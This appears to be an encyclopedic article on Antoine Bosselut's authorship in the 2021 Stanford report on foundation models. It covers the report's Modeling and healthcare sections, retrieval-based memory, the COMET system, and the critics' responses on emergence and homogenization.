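# Antoine Bosselut's part in the 2021 Stanford report on foundation models

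## How the report was written and which parts carry Bosselut's name

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues' *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) is a survey of artificial intelligence by more than 100 researchers at Stanford University. It introduced the term "foundation model" for AI systems, such as the language model GPT-3, that developers train once on a very large and varied body of data and then adapt to many uses. One of the researchers is Antoine Bosselut, a computer scientist who studies how language-processing systems represent and use knowledge of the world. Bosselut's name appears at the head of at least three of the 26 sections: "Modeling" (section 4.1), on the design of the models; "Healthcare and biomedicine" (section 3.1); and "Misuse" (section 5.2), on people who use the models to cause harm, for instance by generating disinformation.

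### Foundation models

These systems are neural networks, mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. To train a network, developers feed it examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to the right ones. In the full text of the report, a foundation model is any model trained this way on broad data at scale that people can then adapt to a wide range of "downstream" tasks, the particular jobs they want it to do. On the report's web page, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues add that the training generally uses self-supervision.

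Self-supervision produces training examples automatically from raw data, without paying people to make them. In ordinary supervised learning, somebody has to attach the right answer to every example, such as the word "cat" to a photograph of a cat, and the cost of that labour limits the amount of data. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learned by filling gaps in text. If "Brussels" is blanked out of the sentence "I like Brussels sprouts", the network uses the remaining words to compute a probability for each word that might fit. The algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the right answer, "Brussels", would be a little more probable next time. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learned in a similar way by predicting the next word from only the words before it. Neither task needs human labels, so almost any text can serve as training material. The material can also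 include images, as with CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021 that learned to match pictures with the words that accompanied them.

Neural networks and self-supervised learning both go back decades, as Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge. The change was in scale, for which they give three causes: faster hardware, much more training data, and the Transformer, a 2017 network design that makes good use of chips working in parallel. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and its successor, GPT-3, had 175 billion.

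Adaptation turns a network that is good at guessing missing words into, for example, a translator or a medical assistant. In fine-tuning, the standard method when the report appeared, developers continue the training on a smaller set of examples from the task, which changes the weights. A user can also leave the weights alone and write a prompt, which describes the task in plain language and may include a few worked examples. GPT-3 could pick up a task this way, although OpenAI had neither trained it specifically to do so nor expected the ability. Some lighter methods freeze the weights and tune only a short string of numbers that goes in with the input. The choice of method depends partly on the access the model's owner allows, since outsiders who can see only a model's outputs are limited to prompting, while full fine-tuning requires a way to change the weights. In a finished product, adaptation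 also includes components around the model, such as a filter for abusive language or a step that checks a generated answer against documents.

On the science exam that New York State sets for eighth-graders, the best system of 2018 scored 73.1%, and a year later an adapted foundation model scored 91.6%. Before 2019, self-supervised language models were one research topic among several in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language. By 2021, nearly every leading NLP system was an adapted version of BERT or of a handful of similar models, and Google's search engine, with some 4 billion users, used BERT as one of its signals. The report's two best-known themes are "emergence", the appearance of abilities that nobody explicitly built in, and "homogenization", the dependence of many applications on a few models.

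Bommasani and colleagues wanted a new name because "pretrained model" and "self-supervised model" described the technique without conveying to outsiders why it mattered, and "language model" left out systems such as CLIP. They also considered "general-purpose model", but it hid the fact that such models are unfinished. They chose "foundation" because a foundation is incomplete by itself and other people build on it. They also meant the word partly as a warning, since a badly made foundation endangers whatever stands on it, and they said they could not yet tell whether this foundation was sound.

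### From a discussion group to a report

The project began in March 2021 as an informal community of Stanford students, faculty and researchers. Some worked on AI, while others wanted to apply the models in healthcare or law, or had questions from ethics and economics. Their discussions kept running into gaps in mutual understanding about how the technology worked, how companies developed it and how to think about the ethical problems. They found that the existing literature covered these topics only in pieces, and in the report they tried to give a fuller picture. The community also led to the founding of the Center for Research on Foundation Models, part of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

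The first version of the report appeared on 16 August 2021, about five months after the group had formed, and a revised version followed in July 2022. The revised sections on security and robustness cite papers from 2022, so a passage in the current text is evidence of what an author thought in August 2021 only if it also appears in the first version.

The 26 sections fall into four parts. Six cover capabilities such as language, vision and robotics; three cover applications (healthcare, law and education); eleven cover technology; and six cover effects on society. Bommasani and colleagues call the writing an experiment and much of the result a survey of existing work, so the people who wrote a section did not necessarily originate the ideas in it. The group also took outside comments, and on the report's web page they thank, among many others, the deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio,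 the philosopher David Chalmers and Google's Jeff Dean.

According to the report's introduction, Percy Liang, a Stanford computer scientist, initiated the report and conceived its framing and structure. He and Rishi Bommasani led what they call a decentralized writing effort and gave guidance on individual sections. Drew Hudson made all the figures, discussing each with the relevant section's authors. A subset of the authors wrote each section, and their names appear at its start. Many discussions spanned several sections, so more people contributed to a section than its author line shows. Not every author holds every view in the report.

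### Bosselut in 2021

Bosselut was an early-career researcher moving between universities at the time. Bosselut received a doctorate from the University of Washington in 2020, according to a biography in *Fellows Community*, the fellowship directory of the research funder Schmidt Sciences. According to Bosselut's website, Bosselut worked with Yejin Choi at Washington, then with Jure Leskovec and Christopher Manning at Stanford as a postdoctoral researcher in the SNAP and NLP groups. Leskovec and Manning both co-authored the 2021 report. EPFL's staff page, *Antoine Bosselut*, also lists an earlier post as young investigator on the Mosaic project at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle.

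EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, had already hired Bosselut to lead a new NLP group, but the Covid-19 pandemic delayed the move. According to *Machines don't understand being wet*, an EPFL profile from Bosselut's first months there, the new assistant professor joined in September. The first version of the report came out in Bosselut's last weeks at Stanford, and the revision came out after Bosselut had been in Lausanne for most of a year.

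The profile also describes Bosselut's research, which dealt with what people leave unsaid. If a friend says that it will snow tonight and that she must get up half an hour earlier tomorrow, a listener infers that she may have to dig out a car, or that the buses may run late or the pavements may be icy. A language system of that period might have learned that water falls from the sky when it rains and that people get wet, without connecting the two. Bosselut was looking for ways to fill such gaps, or to have machines learn to fill them, and told EPFL that the group's research had shown that large language systems acquire more of this background knowledge when trained on more text.

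Some of Bosselut's remarks in the profile are close in tone to the Stanford report. Bosselut thought that in some cases "the capabilities of these systems have outrun our understanding of them", citing GPT-3, because its owner kept it closed to outside study while companies were already building products on it. Bosselut asked whether anyone should be releasing such products and hoped that a better understanding of the models would lead to better regulation. Bosselut also compared the arguments for doing nothing about AI's dangers to those for doing nothing about climate change. This interview is stronger evidence of Bosselut's personal opinions than any sentence in the report, which had many authors.

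### What the author lines establish

The Modeling section has seven authors. Hudson is first and Bosselut second, followed by Alex Tamkin, Omar Khattab, Jared Quincy Davis, Jiaxuan You and Trevor Gale. The healthcare section has thirteen. Michihiro Yasunaga is first and Bosselut tenth, followed by Ehsan Adeli, Leskovec and Russ Altman. The Misuse section has three: Bosselut, Shelby Grossman and Ben Newman.

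Bosselut did not sign the other applications sections, on law and education, or any of the six capabilities sections. Isabel Papadimitriou and Manning wrote Language (2.1), which readers might well credit to him as a language researcher from Stanford's NLP group. In the technology part, he did not sign any section from Training (4.2) to AI safety and alignment (4.9).

Several of those sections cover topics close to Bosselut's own subject. The Language section discusses grounding, the connection of words to the things and actions they refer to, and the section on the philosophy of understanding considers whether a model could grasp meaning without it. The Adaptation section (4.3) covers ways to correct a single faulty output without changing a model's other behaviour. The Systems section (4.5) includes a case study of models that look facts up in a store of text outside their weights, and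 refers the reader to the Modeling section for more. Khattab and Gale signed both Systems and Modeling, so ideas could easily have passed between the two groups. Bosselut may have contributed to some of this material through the discussions mentioned in the contribution statement, but the statement doesn't link him to any particular passage in these sections.

Bosselut's position as ninth on the title page is very weak evidence of how much work Bosselut did, because the list is alphabetical apart from Bommasani and Hudson at the front and Liang at the end. The section lists follow some other order. In computer science the people who did most of the work usually come first, so being second of seven suggests a substantial share in Modeling. Being tenth of thirteen suggests a smaller share in healthcare, although medical research often lists senior researchers last, and the last places here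 go to Leskovec and Altman, both professors. These are guesses from custom, since Bommasani and colleagues give no rule for the order within sections. The Misuse section provides firmer evidence, as an asterisk there marks Bosselut as an equal contributor. The Modeling and healthcare sections have no such marks.

A name on a section means only that the person belonged to the group that wrote it. Bosselut co-wrote the Modeling section with six colleagues, so its arguments can be credited to all seven but not to Bosselut alone, and no paragraph can be identified as Bosselut's. Liang and Bommasani gave guidance on individual sections, and Hudson made the Modeling section's opening diagram, which sets out five properties that a foundation model should have.

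Readers have even less reason to credit Bosselut personally with the term "foundation model" or the report's general argument. Both come from the introduction, which has no author line of its own, and the contribution statement credits the framing to Liang.

The report's sections also don't always agree, even on what a foundation model is. In the section on understanding, Christopher Potts, Thomas Icard and their four co-authors argue that there is no precise technical definition and that self-supervision is arguably the only trait all these models share. The law section's seven authors use their own definition, which covers only self-supervised models that adapt quickly with little further labelled data. The introduction's definition includes neither condition. Bosselut is not credited on any of these three texts.

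The usual citation for the report doesn't show who wrote each section. On the report's web page, Bommasani and colleagues ask readers who cite one section to give its number after the lead author's name, so a reference to the Modeling section is "Bommasani et al., 2021, §4.1". Readers have to open the section to find the names of Hudson, Bosselut and the other five authors.

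## What Bosselut's two sections argued about model design and medicine

In the Modeling section (4.1) of Bommasani and colleagues' report, Hudson, Bosselut and five co-authors name five properties a neural network needs to become a foundation model. Expressivity is the capacity to capture the patterns in rich data such as language and images, and scalability is the ability to make good use of more data and computing power. Multimodality means connecting different kinds of data, such as text, pictures and sound. Memory capacity concerns how a model stores and retrieves what it has learned, and compositionality how it combines familiar parts into new wholes.

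The five properties overlap. *Foundation models in brief* (2022), an outside overview of the field, treats multimodality as part of expressivity and narrows compositionality to modularity, the division of a model into separable parts. Hudson, Bosselut and their co-authors present the properties as goals for future designs but do not propose a way to measure them.

### Attention and the other design goals

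Even a simple neural network can in principle approximate a very wide range of functions, so in practice designs differ mainly in how efficiently they learn from a given kind of data. Earlier designs had built-in assumptions. Convolutional networks, popular for images, process small neighbourhoods of pixels first, and recurrent networks process a sequence one item at a time. Transformers have fewer such assumptions and rely on attention, which compares items directly however far apart they are in the input.

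The Modeling section illustrates attention with the sentence "She ate the ice-cream with the X". If X is "spoon", the last phrase describes how she ate. If X is "strawberries", it describes the ice cream. A plain feed-forward network would process both versions in the same fixed way. A Transformer's computation depends on the sentence, even though its learned weights stay the same. For each word, the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It scores how well one word's query matches the other words' keys, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and uses them to mix the values into a new representation of the word. The model can therefore update its representation of "ate" when X is "spoon", or link X to "ice-cream" when it is "strawberries".

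However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the input's length. An input of 1,000 words needs about a million comparisons, and one of 2,000 words needs about four million. In 2021 this made it hard to process whole books, films or DNA sequences. The authors mention more efficient designs, including the Perceiver and Hudson's own GANformer, in which computation grows only in proportion to the input's length. They leave open how best to balance efficiency and expressivity.

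They generally prefer designs with few built-in assumptions. Such a model learns more slowly from a small amount of data, but it can keep improving as the data grows, and it suits more kinds of input. Scalability also depends on hardware. The Transformer displaced recurrent networks largely because it runs well on parallel chips. A scalable model should also avoid catastrophic forgetting, in which learning new tasks makes a model lose its ability to do old ones.

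The authors leave open how early a multimodal model should combine its inputs. CLIP encodes a picture and a caption separately and compares them only at the end. ViLBERT processes picture and text together from an early stage, which suits questions about what a picture contains. The authors also hold that grounding makes language learning more effective, which other researchers dispute.

Compositionality is the principle that the meaning of a whole follows from its parts and the rules for combining them. It lets people understand phrases they have never heard, but it has exceptions. The "red" of red wine, for example, is a different colour from the "red" of a red onion. Bosselut and his co-authors therefore want a balance between composition and context. They see promise in representing knowledge as a graph, with people, things and events as points and the relations between them as lines,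 because a model could then chain several facts together.

### Knowledge in the weights and knowledge in a separate store

The part on memory (4.1.4) is the closest to Bosselut's own research. Its authors distinguish implicit knowledge, which a network holds in its trained weights, from explicit facts, which a system can keep in an external store. They expect that separating the two will reduce the number of parameters the network needs, let people trace an answer to its source, and make facts easier to change. Researchers had been trying to separate memory from computation since at least 2014, with designs such as Memory Networks and the Neural Turing Machine.

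Peru's change of president in March 2018, when Martín Vizcarra replaced Pedro Pablo Kuczynski, illustrates the difference. Suppose developers had trained a language model on text from 2017. Each sentence that named Kuczynski as president would have slightly adjusted weights across the model, and together these adjustments would have made "Kuczynski" a likely continuation of "The president of Peru is". No single weight holds the fact, and the model has no record of the sentences it learned the fact from. When Kuczynski leaves office, the weights stay the same, and so does the answer. The developers can train a new model on newer text, at great expense. They can also fine-tune the old one on sentences about Vizcarra, or try to edit only the relevant weights, a method that Bosselut later worked on. Both fine-tuning and editing may disturb the model's other answers.

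With explicit storage, the developers replace a document. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, built a system of this kind, which the Modeling authors cite for its updatable memory. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and converted each into a list of numbers. The system converts a question in the same way, finds the five or ten passages that match it best, and gives them to a language model along with the question. In one version, it then weighs the possible answers as follows:

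P(answer | question) ≈ Σ P(passage | question) × P(answer | question, passage)

The sum runs over the retrieved passages, so a passage counts for more if it matches the question well.

To test updating, Lewis and colleagues listed 82 world leaders who had changed between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" With the 2016 copy of Wikipedia, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly. With the 2018 copy, it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the researchers mismatched the copy and the year, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%. Swapping the copy of Wikipedia had updated the system's knowledge without changing its weights. Even with the right copy, about three answers in ten were wrong, since a system can retrieve the wrong passage or draw the wrong answer from the right one.

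There is good evidence for the expected saving in parameters. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, an 11-billion-parameter T5 model answered 34.5% correctly from its weights alone. Lewis and colleagues' system reached 44.5% with a text generator of 400 million parameters. *KARLA* (2026), a paper on connecting language models to knowledge bases, cites research estimating that a model's weights can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter, with patchy coverage of rarely mentioned people and things.

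Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, went further and tried to keep facts out of the model's weights from the start. They marked the factual phrases in the training text and excluded them from the training objective, so the model wasn't trained to predict them. Instead, it learned to query a database at those points and copy in the result. On a test of short factual questions, a version with 360 million parameters matched GPT-4o mini and beat Claude Sonnet 4.5. The facts still take up space, in databases of 240 million to 2.2 billion entries, but each entry is readable and linked to a source document.

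Answers are harder to trace to their sources when a system also stores facts in its weights, because a document shown beside an answer may not be where the answer came from. Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions items for which no retrieved passage contained the answer, drawing on clues in the passages or on its weights. In another test, it used a passage to begin the title "The Sun Also Rises" and then finished the title without depending on any particular passage.

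The Modeling section describes easier updating as the most notable of the three gains. It also makes it a requirement, because facts change and a model must hold its knowledge in a form that allows efficient revision. Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, tested several ways of doing this with events from January 2024 to October 2025, after the models' training data ended. On questions about a single recent fact, GPT-4o scored 15% unaided and 87% with basic retrieval from a database that held only the new events. But on questions about events before 2024, the same database cut its score from 61% to 10%. The model seems to have relied on the new facts even when a question was about the past.

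Fine-tuning, which puts the new facts into the weights, had a milder form of the same fault. It raised the score of Llama 3.1, a smaller model, from 11% to 71% on single recent facts but lowered it from 46% to 35% on older ones. Liu and colleagues got better results by prompting the model to recall the relevant history and then arranging old and new facts on a timeline. With this method, GPT-4o scored 96% on single recent facts and 64% on older ones. In the Peruvian case, a system that replaces one name with the other can no longer identify the president in 2017, so it needs to store dates as well as names.

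A fact that a model learns through further training can also stay isolated from the rest of its knowledge. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026), researchers trained the model Qwen3 on invented facts, including that the United Kingdom's head of state was Sebastian I and that Eleanor Sterling led its government. They then asked who led the government of the country whose head of state was Sebastian I. A version whose training questions each covered only one fact reasoned about Spain and named somebody else. A database query joining the two records would return Sterling.

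The Modeling section warns that a model that relies heavily on retrieval may generalize less well, and it does not recommend moving everything into an external store. A network with limited room has to compress what it reads, which may push it towards general patterns, and a network that can look everything up does less of this compression. The section suggests that GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from a prompt may have arisen from such compression, but it describes no experiment that tests the idea.

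*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against a broad version of the warning. The researchers gave a model with 27 billion parameters a large lookup table for short sequences of words and compared it with a model that had no table but was the same size and used the same amount of computation. The model with the table scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU, a test of knowledge, and 5.0 points higher on BBH, a test of reasoning. The researchers attribute this to lookup taking over the routine work of recognizing familiar phrases, which leaves more of the network free for reasoning. But the table contains numbers learned together with the rest of the network, so the experiment provides little evidence about models that retrieve readable documents. In smaller models, the researchers got the best results by giving the table 20–25% of the spare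 parameters, and the advantage was gone once its share reached about 60%.

### COMET and getting knowledge out of a model

Section 4.1.4 describes three ways to access a system's knowledge. A user can prompt the model, for instance with "The president of Peru is". Developers can fine-tune it to express its implicit knowledge in a new form. The system can also retrieve material from outside the model's weights, from ordinary text or a knowledge graph, which is a collection of facts in a fixed format.

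One of the works that the authors cite for the adaptation route is COMET, a system that Bosselut built before coming to Stanford. Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *COMET*, wanted to expand knowledge graphs about everyday life. An entry in such a graph is a triple of subject, relation and object, for instance "take a nap", "causes", "have energy". People usually leave such things unsaid, so a program that only extracts statements from text will miss many of them. Bosselut's group started with the first GPT model, which OpenAI had already trained on general text, and continued its training on triples. They used two existing graphs: ConceptNet, with 100,000 training triples about ordinary objects and actions, and ATOMIC, with 710,000 about the causes and effects of social events. The model receives the subject and relation and generates the object word by word. Training minimizes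 the quantity

L = −Σ log P(word | all earlier words)

where the sum covers only the words of the object. COMET thus gets its practice on exactly the kind of words that Feldman and colleagues left out of training.

COMET was trained on only one triple about mangoes, which was that people use them for salsa. It still produced "mango is a fruit", while a version without the earlier training on general text produced "mango is a spice". COMET presumably learned that mangoes are fruit from the general text, and learned from the triples how to express it in the right format. Human judges accepted 91.7% of its first-choice answers for ConceptNet and 77.5% for ATOMIC, compared with 86% of ATOMIC's own human-written entries. When Bosselut and colleagues took ten answers to each ATOMIC query instead of one, the judges accepted about 56%. COMET also placed dust in the fridge and a finger at "your finger".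 These mistakes have the same form as the correct triples, and the researchers suggested that people could check the output.

Other researchers soon used COMET itself as a knowledge base. The conversational system in *Conversational Multi-Hop Reasoning with Neural Commonsense Knowledge and Symbolic Logic Rules* (2021) queries it for the conditions and effects of actions, such as needing to pour coffee before drinking it.

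The citations are weak evidence of who contributed what, since co-authors often add references to each other's work. The reference to COMET might suggest that Bosselut wrote the passage on adaptation, and Section 4.1.4 also cites a 2018 paper on external memories that has Bosselut as first author. But the Modeling section also repeatedly cites three papers by Hudson, including in the part on memory, and cites Khattab's work on retrieval once.

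### A central store of medical knowledge

In the healthcare section (3.1), Yasunaga, Bosselut and eleven co-authors propose that a foundation model could become a "central storage of medical knowledge". Doctors and researchers would query it and add new publications, and the public could consult it too. Their reasons are mostly practical. Healthcare accounts for 17% of the US economy, they cite estimates that administrative inefficiency and preventable errors may waste 30% of the spending, and there is a serious shortage of staff.

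In hospitals, an adapted model could summarize a patient's visit from the health record, find similar cases and suggest tests or treatments. Patients could ask it about appointments or preventive care. In drug discovery, researchers must identify a target in the body, such as a protein that contributes to a disease, then find a molecule that acts on it. Taking a drug from discovery to approval typically takes more than ten years and costs over a billion dollars. A model could narrow the search by proposing molecules, and the report cites protein language models that had already predicted which viral mutations might escape the immune response to a vaccine. The report also says that 80% of clinical trials fail. A model could predict problems in a planned trial's design and match patients to suitable studies.

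Most of these uses were still proposals in 2021. Medical data include scans, genetic sequences, tables and notes, and the models of the time generally handled one kind each. The authors also argued that a model's predictions must agree with established medical knowledge, and that it must state its uncertainty or defer to an expert when unsure. It must support its decisions with evidence and logical steps, which existing training objectives did not require. Developers must obey privacy laws such as HIPAA in the United States, possibly by training on records that never leave the hospital. They also need data that represent patients of different sexes, ethnic groups and incomes, because medical datasets and trials have a long history of bias.

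The healthcare section does not explain how a new publication would enter the store. If a doctor's upload has to go into the model's weights, the model needs further training, which could damage its other knowledge. If it goes into an external index, the upload is simple, but the system then has to find the right document and read it correctly. Lewis and colleagues had already suggested using an external index when they proposed giving their system a medical one. This fits the healthcare proposal better, since doctors could also see which documents the system had retrieved.

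### How far a model resembles a database

Both sections treat a foundation model as a store of knowledge that people can fill, consult and revise. Two results fit this view. T5 could answer a third of the questions in the Natural Questions dataset without consulting any documents, so its weights held many facts. COMET's mango example shows that a model can carry knowledge from general text into a new task.

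The comparison with a database is weaker when the answer is missing. A database without an entry for a drug returns an empty result. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words whatever the question, so unless developers have trained it to decline, it will usually produce an answer. Lewis and colleagues asked BART, the language model inside their system, to define the middle ear without giving it any documents. It placed the middle ear "between the middle ear and the nose". A wrong dose in a fluent sentence would be harder to spot. Databases contain errors too, and Lewis and colleagues expected that no external source would ever be entirely factual. But a person who finds a wrong entry in a database can correct it and see who else relied on it. An error in a model's weights has no entry to correct, and people may not notice it until an answer does harm. The healthcare authors'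 demand for stated uncertainty therefore matters more for a language model than for an ordinary reference work.

A model may also have the right fact and fail to use it. In the law section of Bommasani and colleagues' report, Peter Henderson and six co-authors asked GPT-3 about contract clauses that fix the damages for a breach in advance. GPT-3 correctly stated that courts generally enforce such clauses unless the sum is exorbitant, but then awarded a million dollars for the late delivery of a Toyota Corolla. It still awarded the money when the researchers put the rule in the prompt and described the sum there as exorbitant. Retrieval could not have helped, because the prompt already contained the rule. Current models are far more capable, but a medical system could still find the right guideline and misapply it to a patient. To catch the mistake, a doctor would need to see the reasoning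 as well as the source.

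## The report's claims about emergence and homogenization, and its critics

Bommasani and colleagues make their central argument in section 1.1, part of the introduction that Liang conceived, so the argument is not Bosselut's own. It concerns emergence, in which behaviour arises from training without anyone building it in, and homogenization, the sharing of methods as well as models. They trace both trends through three stages of AI research.

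### From shared algorithms to shared models

In the first stage, which began in the 1990s, machine learning algorithms inferred from examples how to solve a task, which programmers had previously specified by hand. One algorithm, such as logistic regression, could serve many applications. But for harder tasks, experts still had to write code that turned raw data into useful features, such as descriptions of the edges and corners in a photograph.

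From around 2010, deep learning replaced hand-designed features with features that neural networks learned from raw pixels during training. The architecture became uniform because the same kind of network could handle many tasks, although developers still trained a separate one for each.

In the third stage, which Bommasani and colleagues date from the end of 2018, the model itself became uniform, as developers adapted BERT or one of its few rivals to almost every language task. Whole abilities also began to emerge. The report's main example is in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from its prompt. If a user writes three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word, the model continues the pattern with a French word. GPT-3 could do this for a wide range of tasks, which Bommasani and colleagues attribute to its scale, more than 100 times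 that of GPT-2. In Axios' *AI's shaky foundations*, Liang said that developers now gather a great deal of data, build a huge model and then "discover what it can do".

Bommasani and colleagues warn that emergence makes aggressive homogenization "risky business". Products adapted from one model inherit its flaws as well as its strengths. If the model's abilities emerged from training, its developers cannot be sure what it can do or how it will fail. A company and all its competitors could therefore build on a flaw that nobody has found yet.

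The report overstates the first step of this argument in section 1.1, where it says that every adapted model "blindly" inherits the flaws. In section 5.6, on the ethics of scale, it acknowledges that developers may remove a fault during adaptation, and it calls for research on how far shared training produces shared failures.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

*Risks of AI Foundation Models in Education* (2021), a commentary on the report, points out that section 5.6 uses "homogenization" in a second sense. The word refers to models and methods in section 1, but in section 5 it refers to what happens to people. For example, someone who applies for several jobs or loans may get the same judgement everywhere because every decision relies on the same model.

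Suppose that three employers each wrongly reject 10% of suitable applicants, and that 1,000 suitable people apply to all three. If the employers' errors are independent, the chance that all three reject a given person is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, so they would all reject about one of the 1,000. If all three use one model that gives the same answer each time, they all reject the same 100 people. Both cases produce 300 wrongful rejections, but independent errors spread them across about 271 people, most of whom are rejected by only one employer.

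The employers in this example are no less accurate with the shared model, so an audit of any one of them would not reveal the problem. The central store of medical knowledge described in the healthcare section raises a similar problem, because a patient who sought a second opinion at another hospital might get the same opinion from the same source.

Section 5.6 extends the concern to culture, since one model used everywhere could spread a single, usually dominant, point of view. The education commentary applies this to schools, where choices about training data could make teaching methods and course content more alike. Even different models can make the same errors if they share training data. For example, image classifiers trained on ImageNet often recognized cows partly by the green grass behind them. But Section 5.6 also says that homogenization is not inevitable, and suggests including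 a wider range of perspectives in the training data.

### Objections to the name

The report drew criticism within days. Its authors held a workshop in August 2021 and later published several commentaries on their research center's website. Much of the argument was about the word "foundation".

In *Response on "Foundation Models"*, Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, objected to the suggestion that language models could be the foundation of AI research as a whole. Malik allowed that this claim might be stronger than the report intended. Malik did not object to the technique itself, and had helped pioneer the use of pretrained networks for detecting objects in images. Malik holds that intelligence develops through perceiving and acting in a physical world, and that language has to be grounded there too. Because language models lacked this grounding, Malik called them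 "castles in the air", though useful ones.

In *Reflections on Foundation Models* (October 2021), Rishi Bommasani and Liang replied that they had chosen "foundation" over "foundational" to avoid this reading, since a foundation can be shaky and is only one part of a building. They had spent several weeks looking for a name, considered "inframodel" and "pluripotent model" among others, and held a tournament open to everyone in the center. They agreed with Malik about grounding and pointed to models that already had some, such as CLIP and MERLOT, a model trained on videos with transcribed speech. These examples address only part of the objection, because matching pictures to captions is still a long way from acting in a physical world.

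The Modeling section, which Bosselut co-wrote, is closer to Malik's position than the dispute over the name suggests. Like Malik, Bosselut and his co-writers favour grounding, and they say that no model yet goes beyond a shallow alignment of vision and language.

Malik's doubt that neglecting perception and action would lead to broad AI has held up less well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that leading models now exceed PhD-level experts on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Models can therefore acquire a great deal of expert knowledge without growing up in a physical world as a child does. But a written test provides little evidence about physical skill, which was a large part of what Malik had in mind.

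Other critics thought the new name would hide an old controversy. In December 2020 Google had dismissed Timnit Gebru, a leader of its AI ethics team, after a dispute over a paper that criticized large language models. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute told Tech Brew that people who searched for "foundation model" would not find that history (*At Stanford's "foundation models" workshop, large language model debate resurfaces*, 2021). Bommasani and Liang conceded the risk but answered that the old name was too narrow and that the new one made existing criticisms more serious, because a fault in a foundation affects everything built on it.

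Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected that the workshop took the models' widespread use for granted. Its topics included how universities, companies and governments could develop them together. "Is 'Don't' a possible answer here?" Bender asked on Twitter, and wondered whether industry would listen if universities and governments gave that answer. Bommasani and Liang replied that the current course was not inevitable. The report's ethics section, in its current text, also discusses when developers should refuse to build a model. It adds that one company's refusal achieves little if a competitor goes ahead, a concern close to Bender's doubt about industry. The only ways it offers to bind the industry are professional norms and law.

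### Novelty, reliability and understanding

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote the longest attack, *Has AI found a new Foundation?* They argued that only the name was new, since developers had been training large networks and adapting them for years. Bommasani and colleagues had acknowledged in the report that the methods were not new, but claimed that scale and widespread adoption had changed how people build AI. By that standard, foundation models were new.

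Marcus and Davis's second objection was that a foundation has to be reliable. A programmer can write a word processor because the operating system underneath almost always stores and retrieves files correctly. GPT-3 was far less reliable. When they prompted it with a story about a thirsty person with a cold who accidentally pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, GPT-3's continuation had the person drink it and die. In another group's test of GPT-3 as a medical adviser, its reply to a tester posing as a suicidal patient encouraged suicide. BERT completed both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a" with "bird".

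They also doubted that these systems understood anything. The report's section on the philosophy of understanding (2.6) distinguishes three views of what it means to understand language: forming the right internal representation of a sentence, knowing what would make the sentence true, or using language in the right way, whatever goes on inside. The section then considers an argument by Bender and Alexander Koller about a creature that intercepts messages between two people and learns to imitate one of them. Bender and Koller argue that the imitation will eventually fail because the creature has never encountered the things the two people talk about. Potts, Icard and their co-authors accept this for a creature that receives only text, but they see no reason in principle why it could not learn what the words refer to if the messages also carried images, sound and sensor readings. They conclude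 that scepticism about future models may be premature, and they leave open whether self-supervision is enough.

Two of the passages that Marcus and Davis quote come from sections that Bosselut signed. The healthcare section claims that foundation models could be adapted to help a surgical robot operate accurately. Marcus and Davis rightly object that the report never explains how, since the section gives the idea one sentence and refers readers to the robotics section. The Modeling section calls for a balance between compositionality and context, which Marcus and Davis call an awkward recasting of Steven Pinker's 1999 book *Words and Rules*. The section acknowledges its debt to "classic ideas from symbolic AI" and cites earlier work on human learning, but it does not mention Pinker there.

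Elsewhere, Marcus and Davis overlook the Modeling section. They say that the report largely avoided the question of what a foundation for AI should look like, and they offer seven requirements, including reusable knowledge, compositionality and common sense. Hudson, Bosselut and their co-authors had listed five in the Modeling section, including memory and compositionality. Bosselut himself researched common sense. Marcus and Davis also write that foundation models have "no natural way to interface with databases", but Lewis and colleagues had connected one to Wikipedia the year before, and the Modeling section cites their work.

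Marcus and Davis's predictions about ability were mostly wrong. They saw "no good reason, beyond mere hope" to think that foundation models would come to reason reliably or absorb new information, and they mocked the report for suggesting that legal reasoning might one day be within reach. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best model tested answered 90.5% of the questions correctly. Their doubts about reliability hold up better, because a lawyer would have to check every answer from a model that gets about one in ten wrong. The test also used multiple-choice questions, which are easier to score than a legal brief.

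Marcus and Davis shared Bender's concern that attention to these models would "suck the oxygen out of the room" for other research, and Malik wanted universities to let "a thousand flowers bloom". Bommasani and Liang answered that many members of their center worked on other approaches, and that the approaches could complement each other. For example, a foundation model might quickly generate solutions that a slower, more structured system then checks. This shows that the methods are compatible, but it doesn't address the critics' concern about who would get the money and the students.

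### Whether abilities really appear suddenly

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thought emergence was changing AI as a discipline. In a June 2022 column for Communications of the ACM, he observed that engineers do not normally celebrate unexpected properties in the things they design. He thought AI researchers were starting to resemble biologists, who observe an organism and try to work out what it can do. Section 1.1 of the report makes a similar point about the difficulty of understanding these models, so Kambhampati was developing the report's argument more than opposing it.

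Jacob Steinhardt (2021), in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, accepted both of the report's themes but wanted to define emergence more strictly, as a change in quantity that produces a change in kind, such as ice melting. For example, GPT-3's ability to do arithmetic appeared over a 30-fold increase in model size. Steinhardt expected dangerous abilities such as hacking to arrive in the same way, possibly too quickly for anyone to respond. He thought homogenization would slow the response further because so much would depend on models that are hard to replace.

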